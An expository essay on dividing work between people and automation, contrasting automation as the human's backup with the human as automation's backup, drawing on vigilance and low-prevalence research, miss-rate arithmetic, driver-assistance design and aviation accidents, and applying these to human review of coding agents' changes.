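# Automation as the human's backup and the human as automation's backup

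## Two ways to divide acting and checking

A person and a machine that share a task can split the doing and the checking in two ways. With automation as backup, the person does the task, and the automation warns or steps in when it detects an error. With the human as backup, the automation does the task, and the person must notice and correct its failures. Engineers have built both arrangements into aircraft, cars and hospital software, and more recently into programming tools.

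A single car can use both arrangements. While the driver steers and controls the speed, automatic emergency braking monitors the road ahead and brakes if a collision is imminent and the driver has not responded enough. On a motorway, the same driver may switch on partial automation, which the engineering body SAE classes as Level 2 on its scale from zero to five. The car then steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises.

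The two arrangements differ in who acts by default, who must notice the other's error, and what happens if the checker does nothing. With emergency braking, the driver controls the car and the system must detect the driver's errors. If it fails to detect a stopped lorry, the car continues as the driver was driving it, and the risk is the same as without the system, unless having the system has made the driver less careful. Under partial automation, the car drives itself while the driver watches for its errors. If it steers towards a barrier while the driver is looking elsewhere, it hits the barrier.

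Code review raises the same questions at a slower pace. Programmers usually submit a change to a shared code base as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague reads before anyone merges it. When a developer writes the change and an AI tool comments on it, the developer acts and the tool must catch the developer's errors. If the tool posts nothing, the change still goes to the same tests and human reviewers as it would have without the tool. The roles reverse when a coding agent, an AI system that plans changes, edits files and runs tests with little human input, opens the pull request and a developer reviews it. The effect of the developer's inaction then depends on the project's rules. Where a merge needs approval, an unread pull request stays unmerged, but defects get through when the reviewer approves it after a glance.

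Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, asked whether an automatic system should change the aircraft's configuration and inform the pilot, or change it only after the pilot acknowledges. Waiting for acknowledgment guards against an absent checker, but only in tasks that allow the delay, which driving at motorway speed does not. Where automation is the backup, designers also have to decide whether the human or the automation has final authority when they disagree. Young, Stanton and Harris, in *Driving automation*, contrast the "hard" protection on the Airbus A320 and A340, which can override the pilot, with the "soft" protection on the Boeing 777, which cannot.

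### How checking fails

A person who serves as backup has to watch for something that seldom happens. Psychologists call the ability to keep doing this vigilance, and the decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth wanted to know how long airborne radar operators' shifts should last. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved one step a second around a blank dial and to report the rare skips, 12 in every 20 minutes. They missed many more skips after the first half hour, as Shalev recounts in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, and a 30-minute break fully restored their performance.

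Researchers still disagree about why detection falls. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of research, discusses three explanations. Watchers may lose sensitivity, which makes them less able to tell a real signal from the background. They may adopt a stricter criterion and need more evidence before reporting a signal. Or they may have stopped attending to the display because they are looking away, daydreaming or asleep. Two studies in 1963 reached different conclusions: Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. The review urges caution about the evidence for lost sensitivity, partly because inattention alone produces data that look much like a combination of lost sensitivity and a stricter criterion. The cause matters for a supervising driver because a clearer view of the hazard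 may help someone who is watching but unsure, but does little for someone looking at a phone.

It is also unclear how far the clock test applies to harder kinds of monitoring. Wiener and Curry pointed out that vigilance research mostly tested perception, such as spotting a light, whereas a pilot monitoring fuel has to calculate. An aircraft that is 100 miles from its destination, flying at 200 miles an hour and burning 100 gallons an hour, needs 50 gallons to get there. If the gauge shows 40, that is an emergency, even though nothing on the panel has moved suddenly. Reviewing code is more like monitoring fuel than like watching Mackworth's clock.

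Complacency is a different failure, in which a person checks automation, or the situation it covers, less than its real failure rate warrants. It can occur without a long watch. A developer who has merged fifty clean changes from a coding agent and skims the fifty-first is complacent if the agent's true defect rate called for a proper reading, but skimming may be sensible if the agent fails only once in a million changes. Judging whether someone is complacent therefore requires knowing how often the automation fails, which the person doing the checking often does not know. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, finds complacency in situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The habit may also persist after a person stops using the automation that produced it. A flight training manager wrote to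 Wiener and Curry about good first officers who, after eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011, became inactive or complacent when they went back to the Boeing 707 to train for command. The airline doubled their en-route training time.

Automation bias means letting an automated cue replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong automated cue. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes a simulated flight task with examples of both. Students tracked a target with a joystick and watched a set of gauges, while a computer aid announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. A student made an omission error by not responding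 when a gauge entered its red zone without a prompt from the aid, and a commission error by following a recommendation that the gauges contradicted. Students who had no aid missed far fewer of the unannounced events, so the aid itself, and not only the tedium of watching, accounts for many of the misses.

The aid in that experiment was meant as a backup, so automation bias also affects people who are not supervising machines. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes the same two errors in people who wrote prescriptions with software that issues safety alerts. They overlooked dangerous prescriptions when no alert appeared, and they acted on false alerts. A person can come to treat the alarm as the main detector and their own checking as the backup, a shift that Earl Wiener named primary-secondary task inversion. The design still has automation as the backup, but the person has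 stopped doing the part of the job that the design assumes they will do.

### Names for the distinction

The distinction goes by several names, whose meanings do not match exactly. Toyota calls its two lines of research on automated driving Guardian and Chauffeur. With Guardian, the driver controls the car except when the system anticipates or identifies an incident and makes a correction in coordination with the driver's input. Toyota took the idea from fighter aircraft, whose flight-control software translates the pilot's stick movements thousands of times a second and keeps the aircraft within a safe envelope. The envelope is harder to compute for a car because it depends on what nearby vehicles and pedestrians are about to do, as well as on the car's own dynamics. In December 2019, Toyota described Chauffeur's goal as a car that ultimately drives without human oversight or fallback responsibility.

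So if Chauffeur succeeds, it has no human backup. People serve as the backup between the two programmes, where the car drives but still needs a supervisor. Ryan Eustice, who led automated driving at Toyota's research institute, told a conference audience that the problem in this middle range, at Levels 2 and 3, is keeping the human engaged enough to provide the vigilance required, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy*. He added that Guardian does not really map onto the SAE scale, because the levels describe how far a system relieves the driver of the task. A car can check its driver very well without taking over any of the routine driving.

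In *Preface to the Special Section on Human Factors and Automation in Vehicles*, Merat and Lee (2012) introduced ten studies of drivers and found two design philosophies in them, "automate driving" and "support driving". Several of the studies suggested that the automate philosophy can delay drivers' responses when they have to take over. The support philosophy includes more than backup. One of the designs guides the driver through bends by applying continuous forces to the steering wheel, so it works alongside the driver instead of acting only after an error. Merat and Lee also warn that safety may depend on whether drivers adopt the role that designers assume, since a driver may instead be doing office work, such as taking a conference call.

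AI researchers use "human in the loop" for nearly any system that involves a person. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that many of these systems are instead "AI-in-the-loop", because the person makes the decision. They reserve "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI decides and people correct it, such as a video recommender that takes feedback from users. Their example of an AI-in-the-loop system involves a physician who prescribes oral steroids for knee pain in a patient with diabetes. The software suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes, and she either explains that the pain is acute or changes the prescription.

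A physician who uses AI software can still treat patients without it. Natarajan and colleagues therefore argue that an AI-in-the-loop system like this should be tested by comparing the whole process with and without the AI, using results such as patients' health. They consider accuracy scores for the AI alone suitable for systems in which the AI decides. A system's classification can also change while it is in use. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, observe that authority moves towards AI agents as they begin to execute actions themselves, and that humans then become involved only when risk or uncertainty triggers it.

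### Authors and reviewers of code

Dividing the work between one person and one machine leaves out two other pairs. Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2025), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, surveyed 100 developers at five companies, among them SAP and Ericsson, about how they expected code review to change over five years. From the answers they drew a chart with two axes. One runs from code that a human writes to code that a large language model (LLM) writes, and the other runs from human to LLM reviewers. Its corners look like this:

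| | A human reviews | An LLM reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **A human writes** | Ordinary review between colleagues | Automation as backup |
| **An LLM writes** | Human as backup | No human in either role |

Wiener and Curry had drawn a similar chart for the cockpit. Its axes were control and monitoring, and they stressed that designers can automate either one independently. An autopilot automates control and leaves the pilot monitoring the computer. A ground proximity warning automates monitoring, so the computer monitors the pilot. They listed high workload and fatigue at the manual end of the chart, and boredom, complacency and the erosion of competence at the automated end.

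The human-human corner provides a baseline, since the number of defects people miss in an agent's code is hard to interpret without knowing how many they miss in a colleague's. In the corner with no human, the system that acts and the system that checks may make the same errors. One developer in the survey doubted that AI could both write and review, because "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it". The severity of this problem presumably depends on how much the two systems have in common. Toyota proposed that Guardian could back up any company's self-driving system, which would allow different companies to build the machine that acts and the machine that checks.

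Dorner and colleagues treat both axes as continuous, since a developer may write half a function and accept the other half from a model. The survey recorded expectations, so the chart shows possible ways of working but not how well any of them catches defects. In five years, 47 percent of the developers expected to spend more time on review and 23 percent expected to spend less. Several expected more because of the volume of AI-written code that people would have to read.

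### Mixed cases

Some tools draft and check in the same process. An agent writes a change, an AI reviewer comments on it, and a developer reads the result. One respondent to the survey expected to have to review both the code and the AI's review of it. The developer is still the backup, but now also has to weigh the AI reviewer's report when it finds nothing wrong. Such a report deserves some suspicion. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias among clinicians is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

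A car may switch between the arrangements several times in one trip, and switching creates problems of its own. Merat and Lee point out that an emergency may require a response within milliseconds, while a driver who has left the control loop may need seconds to re-enter it. In one of the studies they introduce, tired drivers were more likely to turn the automation on, which makes them the backup when they are less able to take over.

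The hardest case to classify is an automated adviser that gives its suggestion before the person has formed a judgment. Natarajan and colleagues count a physician who picks a treatment from a set of AI-generated candidates as working with AI in the loop, because she makes the final choice. In their steroid example, however, the physician had formed her own view before the software flagged the patient's diabetes. With a list of candidates, the software makes the first assessment and she checks it, so she is already close to being the backup if the roles are divided by who acts by default. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, although they had full authority to disagree. A clinician who reads the trace before opening the automated interpretation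 at least has her own judgment to compare with it.

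## What error rates and attention predict

A driver and an automated system that each miss a few hazards can together miss very few. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an example when he commented on Toyota's Guardian project in MIT Technology Review's *Toyota Tests Backseat-Driver Software That Could Take Control in Dangerous Moments*. If the driver and the automation each have a 99 percent chance of detecting hazards, he said, the combination has a 99.99 percent chance. He thought this would be much easier to achieve than a fully automated car that reached 99.99 percent by itself.

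### Multiplying miss rates

The figure comes from multiplying the two miss rates, the shares of hazards that the driver and the system each fail to catch. The driver misses 1 hazard in 100. If the system then misses 1 in 100 of the hazards that the driver missed, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both:

driver's miss rate × system's miss rate = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

This assumes that the driver's and the system's misses are independent, so that the system does as well on the hazards the driver misses as it does on hazards in general. It will often do worse, because fog and low sun can impair a camera's view as well as a driver's, and a pedestrian in dark clothing at night is hard for both to see.

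The correlation between the misses measures how far they tend to coincide. For miss rates *a* and *b* and a correlation *r*, the joint miss rate is

*ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

The second term follows from the definition of correlation, which is the joint miss rate minus *ab*, divided by the product of the two misses' standard deviations. With both miss rates at 0.01 and a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives 0.0001 + 0.00099, or about 0.0011, which is about eleven times the rate for independent misses. The pair then detects 99.89 percent of hazards. The system misses 1 percent of hazards overall, but about 11 percent of those the driver misses. Even a correlation of 0.01 would make the joint miss rate about twice the rate for independent misses.

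Laboratory studies of visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, give mixed evidence on how much misses cluster on particular targets. Wolfe and Choi report in *Error-prone states in visual search* (2025) that people who search for a letter T among Ls miss 5 to 10 percent of targets, and that earlier work found these errors largely random. Someone who missed a T once was not much more likely to miss it when shown the same display again. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that when displays had two types of target, people missed the same type on both viewings 12.8 percent of the time, compared with the 6.8 percent expected by chance. Both results concern one person looking twice. A car with radar and its driver may fail on quite different hazards, so engineers would have to measure how the errors correlate for each pairing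 of driver and car.

The rate of uncaught errors is the doer's error rate multiplied by the checker's miss rate, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. If whoever does the task gets 1 percent of 10,000 decisions wrong and the checker misses 1 percent of those 100 errors, 1 error remains, whether the person or the machine does the checking. An engineer may find it easier to build a good checker than a good driver, as Shladover's comment implies. But if the machine is equally good in both roles and the correlation stays the same, any difference between the arrangements has to come from how each role affects the person's miss rate.

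That effect could be large. If a tired monitor misses, say, 30 percent of the machine's 100 errors, 30 remain, so much of the promised safety depends on the monitor's attention. Thirty is still fewer than the 100 errors the person would have made alone. But if the machine gets more than about 3.3 percent of decisions wrong, a monitor who misses 30 percent of those errors lets more than 100 through, which is worse than the person working alone.

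Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, describe a driver's attention with a quantity called alpha, which runs from 0 for someone asleep at the wheel to 1 for someone fully aware of the traffic. They assume that safe manual driving requires an alpha of 1. When the car steers and controls its own speed, alpha can be anywhere from 0 to 1 without affecting how the car drives. If alpha is treated as the share of time spent attending, and a driver catches 99 percent of hazards while attending and none otherwise, an alpha of 0.7 gives a miss rate of about 30 percent. This estimate is a little high, because some hazards develop slowly enough for the driver to look up in time.

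With automation as backup, the person keeps doing the task but may still become less careful. The arrangement reduces the number of missed hazards only if

hazards met with the system × new human miss rate × system's miss rate < hazards met without it × old human miss rate

The number of hazards appears on both sides because drivers may take more risks when a system protects them. If the number stays the same, it cancels out, and the benefit lasts until the human miss rate has grown by a factor of one divided by the system's miss rate. If the system misses 1 percent of hazards, that factor is 100, so a driver who used to miss 1 percent would have to start missing all of them before the benefit disappeared. If the system misses half of all hazards, the benefit disappears once the driver's miss rate doubles. Where misses are correlated, the relevant figure is the system's miss rate on the hazards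 that the driver misses. In the earlier example that was about 11 percent, which allows roughly a ninefold increase.

### Rare failures

A person's miss rate also depends on how often there is something to find. Suppose that one moment in 100 requires a driver to respond to a hazard, and that the automation handles 99 percent of these. A driver who supervises the automation has to step in at one moment in 10,000, while a driver who has the same system as a backup still deals with hazards at one moment in 100. As the automation improves, the supervisor has to step in even less often.

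People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Because of this low-prevalence effect, a checker's record on common errors is a poor guide to performance on rare ones. If the same rates applied to the 10,000 decisions, the monitor would miss 30 of the machine's 100 errors. A manager who had tested the monitor on material that was half errors would expect only 7 misses.

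Better automation would still leave fewer errors in total. If a machine got half of its 10,000 decisions wrong, a monitor with a 7 percent miss rate would miss 350 of the 5,000 errors. Cutting the machine's errors fiftyfold, to 100, would reduce the number missed to 30, about a twelvefold improvement. The low-prevalence effect therefore takes away part of the gain from better automation, and the human backup would catch fewer errors than multiplying two fixed miss rates would suggest.

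The decline may be steeper when each kind of failure is very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The psychologist Stephen Mitroff compared this with mammography, in which perhaps one examination in 100 shows a cancer but any particular sign of cancer may be ten times rarer. Someone supervising automation that fails in many different ways would face a similar mixture of failures, with each kind rarer than failure overall.

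People can miss even very dangerous road hazards more often when hazards are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined the results of five online experiments with danger ratings from a separate group of 48 drivers. In the experiments, people watched a third of a second of dashcam footage and judged whether it showed a hazard that required an immediate response. With feedback after every answer, they missed the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when hazards appeared in 4 percent of clips as when they appeared in half. In the experiment with the rarest hazards, telling half of the participants about the effect beforehand made no difference.

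The usual explanation is that people change how much evidence they require before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people adopted a much stricter criterion for reporting one, but their sensitivity did not reliably fall. This matches one side of the dispute about the vigilance decrement. The shift in criterion did not differ reliably between novices and professional searchers such as radiologists, which suggests that experience offers little protection.

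The size of the effect outside the laboratory is less certain. The criterion shifted more in studies that told people after each trial whether they had been right, which for rare targets mostly means confirming that nothing was there. Someone who reviews an agent's code may hear about missed defects months later or never. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in many real settings. They also found larger shifts in smaller studies, a possible sign of publication bias. The studies could also understate the effect, because few used targets rarer than 1 percent, and good automation would fail less often than that.

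Other researchers attribute more of the misses to haste or inattention. People answer faster when targets are rare, and *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many of the misses were slips that people corrected when they had the chance. Unlike a driver, a code reviewer can often correct a hasty approval by reopening the change. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's thoughts drifted as they searched for targets that appeared on 10 or 50 percent of trials. They blame mind wandering for most of the misses.

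Attempts to remove the effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that one research group tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines the related idea of planting known targets among the real material. A software team could similarly seed an agent's changes with known defects, although reviewers would then spend some of their time finding errors that the team had planted.

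### What a check is worth

A person may also check less because checking no longer seems worth the time. Suppose a developer takes 20 minutes to review a coding agent's change, catches 90 percent of defective changes, and saves ten hours of repair for each one caught. If one change in ten is defective, the average review saves 54 minutes of repair, so it is worth doing. If the agent improves until one change in a hundred is defective, the average review saves 5.4 minutes of repair, which is less than the review takes, so a developer who wants to save time will merge without reading.

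The share of changes that are defective after merging is the same in both cases. With the weaker agent, 10 percent of changes are defective and the developer lets a tenth of those through, which leaves 1 percent. With the better agent, 1 percent are defective and the developer lets them all through. The agent's tenfold improvement saves the developer time but doesn't improve the merged code. These figures are hypothetical, and with different ones the better agent could lead to fewer merged defects or more.

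The developer in this example isn't complacent either, provided that the ten hours include all the harm a defect causes, but often they will not. If users suffer most of the harm, a review saves the developer an even smaller share of the time it saves everyone, and the employer may want a thorough review that the developer has little reason to carry out. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a model of this problem by Bastani and Cachon, who studied the contracts an employer would need to sustain human oversight and showed that more reliable AI can make vigilance harder to reward. In another model that it cites, by Lu and Tomlin, managers may put less effort into forecasting demand once their company has a machine that predicts it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* itself adds that workers may misjudge what the AI can do, and their effort will then depend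 on what they believe it can do.

People have the same incentive to stop paying attention when automation is their backup. If emergency braking catches 99 percent of hazards, a driver's own alertness prevents only a hundredth as many collisions as it would without the braking, so the driver has as little incentive to keep looking as someone supervising an equally good automated car. But doing the task still requires some attention. A driver has to look at the road to steer, and a programmer has to think about a function to write it, whereas a supervisor can stop paying attention and the work continues. This seems the best theoretical reason to expect that people will miss less when automation is their backup. They may still miss some things, as when a driver keeps to a lane but overlooks a cyclist.

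### False alarms

A backup that misses little can still cause trouble by raising alarms when nothing is wrong. Suppose again that the person makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and that the automated checker catches 99 of them. The checker also examines 9,900 correct decisions. If it objects to 1 percent of those, it raises 99 false alarms, and half of its alerts are right. If it objects to 5 percent, it raises 495 false alarms, and only a sixth of its alerts are right. The share falls further when the person makes fewer errors:

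| Errors in 10,000 decisions | False alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 100 | 5% | 99 | 495 | 17% |
| 10 | 1% | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 5% | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

A careful person therefore receives the least trustworthy alerts, even when the checker's accuracy has not changed. The same is true of collision warnings in cars. Collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings come before an actual near-collision, according to earlier research and ordinary driving data cited in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026).

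Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two ways people can respond to a warning system, compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, as when a driver brakes at a beep. Reliance means relaxing when the alarm is silent, as when a driver looks away because there has been no beep. An earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), pointed to this distinction and found that people did not make the best use of warnings, whether or not the warnings were valid.

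Compliance and reliance affect different parts of the break-even condition. Too little compliance raises the system's effective miss rate, because a warning the driver ignores helps no more than no warning. If the driver acts on only half of the correct warnings, a system that misses 1 percent of hazards effectively misses about half, and the driver's own miss rate only has to double for the benefit to disappear. Too much reliance raises the driver's own miss rate and can lead to the omission errors that researchers have measured in people who use automated aids.

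Some reliance is reasonable. In the example with 100 errors and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the checker stays silent on about 9,800 decisions, and only 1 of them is wrong, whereas 1 decision in 100 was wrong before the check. But the right amount of reliance depends on how many errors the checker misses. If it missed 30 percent of them, about 1 silent decision in 330 would be wrong, and the person would see no difference on the screen. False alarms are easy to notice, but people may discover misses only after an accident, so they probably learn faster how far to comply than how far to rely.

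Studies disagree about how false alarms affect compliance. Song and Wolfe cite repeated findings that people respond less to a warning after false alarms, known as the cry-wolf effect. They also cite driving-simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with warnings than without, even though more than 20 percent of the warnings were false. Designers cannot avoid the problem by warning earlier, because a system that predicts further ahead is wrong more often.

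Earlier warnings help when they are correct. In Song and Wolfe's first experiment, 46 drivers watched road videos and indicated whether a hazard was on the left or the right. They responded an average of 77 milliseconds after the hazard began when a beep came half a second before it, and 289 milliseconds after when the beep and the hazard came together. The earliest beep reduced accuracy by about 3 percent. Every video contained a hazard, so the participants had no reason to distrust the beep.

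### When a car should intervene

A car that brakes or steers by itself does not need the driver's compliance, but a false alarm can make it brake or steer when it shouldn't. Shladover said in MIT Technology Review that if Guardian warned or intervened when the driver had read the situation correctly, it would undermine the driver's trust and could even lead to new kinds of accidents.

The break-even condition leaves out this harm, which can easily be large enough to matter. With 100 human errors and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the system prevents 99 errors and makes 495 wrong interventions. It does more harm than good if the average wrong intervention causes more than a fifth of the harm of an error. If the person makes only 10 errors, the limit falls to about a fiftieth. A system that backs up a competent driver must therefore be wrong very rarely or do very little harm when it is wrong.

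Ryan Eustice of Toyota suggested that the car could explain its interventions to the driver, or mention afterwards that it had detected a close call but not intervened. Telling drivers about close calls might also help them stay alert. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which feedback that emphasised misses made people more willing to report rare targets.

Huang, McGill and colleagues (2020), in *CARPAL*, set out a rule for deciding when a car should take over. Most of them worked at Toyota's research institute, and some at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their system predicts several paths that the driver might take over the next three seconds and compares them with paths from a backup planner. Each path gets a score with two parts. One part rewards distance from obstacles, and it changes most when an obstacle is close. The other part, which has a weight of 0.1, rewards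 staying near the places where the driver seems to intend to go. The system then applies the following rule:

- If the driver's predicted paths score at least as well on average as the backup paths, the car stays out.
- If the backup paths score better and the system is confident in both scores, the car intervenes.
- If the backup paths score better but the system is not confident enough in one or both scores, the car only warns.

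The system compares the driver's plan with the backup plan so that it doesn't intervene when the backup is no better. Because the second part of the score favours what the driver was already going to do, the backup plan usually scores higher only when the driver is about to pass too close to something. The system measures confidence by how much the scores vary, and for the backup planner it allows for the chance that the car's perception has missed an obstacle or detected one that isn't there. When there is a considerable chance that the driver's plan is better, Huang and colleagues have the system warn the driver instead of intervening. They say this reflects people's willingness to accept human errors but not those of automated systems.

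In one example, the driver is heading for a near collision with a parked car. The system's scores show with high confidence that its own path is safer, so it intervenes. In another, construction cones make the scene unfamiliar and the scores uncertain. The system only warns the driver, and the recording shows that the driver was safe. This avoids a wrong intervention, but the driver gets only a warning in unfamiliar scenes. If drivers also miss more hazards in those scenes, the driver's and the system's failures will be correlated.

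The test data came from about 30 hours of recorded city driving by a trained safety driver. The recordings contained no dangerous moments, so Huang and colleagues created some by altering a tenth of the test examples. They either lengthened the driver's path by 20 percent, so that it sometimes hit an obstacle, or added obstacles to the camera image. CARPAL did better than two simpler methods at catching the dangerous cases without intervening in safe ones. One of the simpler methods assumed that the car would continue at its current speed, so it raised more false alarms when drivers would have slowed down as they approached an obstacle. The tests covered only the choice of whether to intervene. Because they used recordings, they could not show whether drivers would comply with the warnings or come to rely on the interventions.

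Another approach is to make each intervention as small as possible. *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) describes a system that lets the person's command through unless it would lead to a state from which no action could avoid a collision. The system then substitutes the safe command closest to the one the person gave, so a mistaken correction should do less harm than a mistaken takeover. It finds that command by simulating thousands of possibilities at every step, and it never has to guess where the person wants to go. In a study with 20 people who controlled a simulated balancing robot and a simulated race car, the system improved safety, and the participants reported high satisfaction and little frustration. They were told only to try to avoid unsafe areas, so the study did not test whether wrong corrections would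 make people miss a turning or arrive late.

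## Accidents in which the roles changed places

Airline pilots have worked for decades with an automated backup called the altitude alerter. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft from colliding largely by assigning them different altitudes, usually at least 1,000 feet apart, and pilots have to stay within 300 feet of theirs. The alerter signals when the aircraft is approaching its assigned altitude or has strayed from it. Pilots were supposed to track the altitude themselves and use the alerter as a check, but some came to depend on it.

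### How crews came to wait for the altitude alerter

When a controller clears a flight to a new altitude, one pilot reads the instruction back and a pilot sets the figure in the altitude alerter's window. *Altitude Deviations* (Palmer, Hutchins and colleagues, 1993) describes what normally follows. The pilots keep track of the altitude as the aircraft climbs or descends. With 1,000 feet to go, the pilot who is not flying says so aloud. With 900 feet to go, the alerter on Boeing aircraft turns on a light, and some aircraft also sound a chime then. If the aircraft later strays from the assigned altitude by more than a few hundred feet, an alarm sounds.

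In reports from the late 1970s, pilots complained that the chime went off so often that they no longer heard it. Critics also argued that crews had stopped monitoring their altitude and relied on the chime to tell them when to level off. Wiener called this primary-secondary task inversion. The pilots had become the chime's backup and would discover its failures only if they happened to look at the altimeter.

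One crew was descending to 15,000 feet on autopilot while both pilots programmed a holding pattern, the circuit an aircraft flies while it waits to land. The captain entered the wrong starting point, and the aircraft turned left. He switched off the autopilot to stop the turn, which also cancelled the automatic level-off. At about 14,600 feet the alarm sounded, and the captain announced "Out of 16 for 15", the call for 1,000 feet to go. He had apparently mistaken the alarm for the chime that goes with that call, although the altimeter in front of him showed that the aircraft was already too low. Palmer and colleagues consider the call a good example of the inversion. They also credit the alerter with catching the error, though only after the aircraft had descended past its assigned altitude.

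The same pilots had noticed the unwanted turn at once. The turn was an unexpected event, whereas the missing level-off was the absence of an event they expected later, and Palmer and colleagues argue that people are much slower to detect an absence. Someone waiting for an alarm has the same difficulty when the alarm fails, because they also hear silence when nothing is wrong.

The chime later became optional because of the complaints, and only some of the newer airliners had it. Several pilots then blamed its absence for their errors. One crew was cleared to descend to 3,000 feet on the way into New York's JFK airport and was at 2,200 feet when the controller told them to climb. The autopilot had indicated that it was levelling off, but the aircraft kept descending while the crew went through a checklist and a briefing. The pilot who reported the incident thought a sound would have prevented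 it, since the aircraft had only a dim light. This is ambiguous evidence for the inversion, because the crew had no chime to wait for. The pilot also admitted to some complacency, having never seen the autopilot on that type of aircraft miss an altitude. Wiener (1985), in *Cockpit Automation*, suggested that such reliability may be part of the problem, because it casts doubt on pilots' ability to monitor the equipment.

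Palmer and colleagues describe a proposal by Lyddane that the alert sound only when the aircraft had to level off immediately to avoid passing its target altitude. Pilots would rarely hear it, so they would be less likely to ignore it. They might still come to rely on it, since an alert that is nearly always right gives them even less reason to watch the altimeter.

On newer airliners the autopilot usually levels the aircraft off, so the pilots back it up and the altitude alerter backs up the pilots. But the altitude set in the alerter's window is also the autopilot's target, so if a pilot sets the wrong one, the autopilot levels off there and the alerter gives no warning. Near Denver, a controller told a crew to cross a point at 13,000 feet, and the first officer set 11,000. The captain, who was flying by hand, noticed that he was falling behind the descent shown on his display. He saw 11,000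 in the window and asked about it, but the first officer confirmed it. The controller pointed out the error as they approached 11,000 feet.

### Alerts that crews missed or wrongly obeyed

In December 1972, an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was approaching Miami on a clear night when a landing gear light failed to come on. A controller sent the aircraft west at 2,000 feet while the crew investigated, with the autopilot flying. As Wiener and Curry recount, the captain and first officer took out the light fitting to check the bulb and had trouble putting it back together. Meanwhile, the autopilot disengaged, and the aircraft began a slow descending spiral. The cockpit voice recorder picked up the chime of the altitude alert. A radar operator in Miami saw the descent and asked an ambiguous question. The crew flew into the ground without noticing that they had left 2,000 feet.

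The pilots were the autopilot's backup, but they missed its disengagement. They also missed the sound of the alerter, which was their own backup. An alert that only makes a sound cannot be fully independent of the person it protects, because it works only if that person notices and understands it. The faulty light that distracted the pilots from the altimeter probably distracted them from the chime too.

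Palmer and colleagues write that diagnosing a fault is notorious for drawing attention away from routine monitoring. They add that redundant checks are often the first thing busy and tired crews drop, although that is when they need them most. The autopilot can make matters worse by disengaging so smoothly that nobody notices. Wiener and Curry mention a Boeing 707 whose autopilot disengaged this way while the aircraft was cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic. It lost 30,000 feet before the crew recovered.

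The Nord 262, a twin-engined propeller aircraft, had an autofeather to prevent crew members from shutting down the wrong engine in an emergency. When the device detected a loss of engine power during take-off or the initial climb, it turned the propeller blades edge-on to the airflow to reduce drag. In March 1979, a Swift Aire Lines Nord 262 had just left Los Angeles when the autofeather wrongly feathered the right propeller. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was working, and the aircraft ditched in the Pacific, with loss of life. Investigators found that the right engine had never lost power. A broken hydraulic hose had set off the autofeather, and such false activations were not unusual on the Nord 262.

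The pilots had two working engines and nothing to diagnose until the device acted. They then had to work out what it had done, shortly after take-off, which made them the backup for a device meant to back them up. The intervention had also created the situation in which people tend to shut down the wrong engine. The harm from a wrong intervention therefore depends partly on how well people can recover from it, as well as on how often it happens.

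A false warning can also cause an accident if the crew obeys it. In 1976, a Texas International DC-9 was about to lift off from Denver when its stall warning shook the control column. The airspeed and nose angle were normal, and both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on take-off before. They still aborted the take-off, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Wiener and Curry think the pilots probably had little choice but to believe the warning, because continuing in an aircraft that could not fly might have been much worse.

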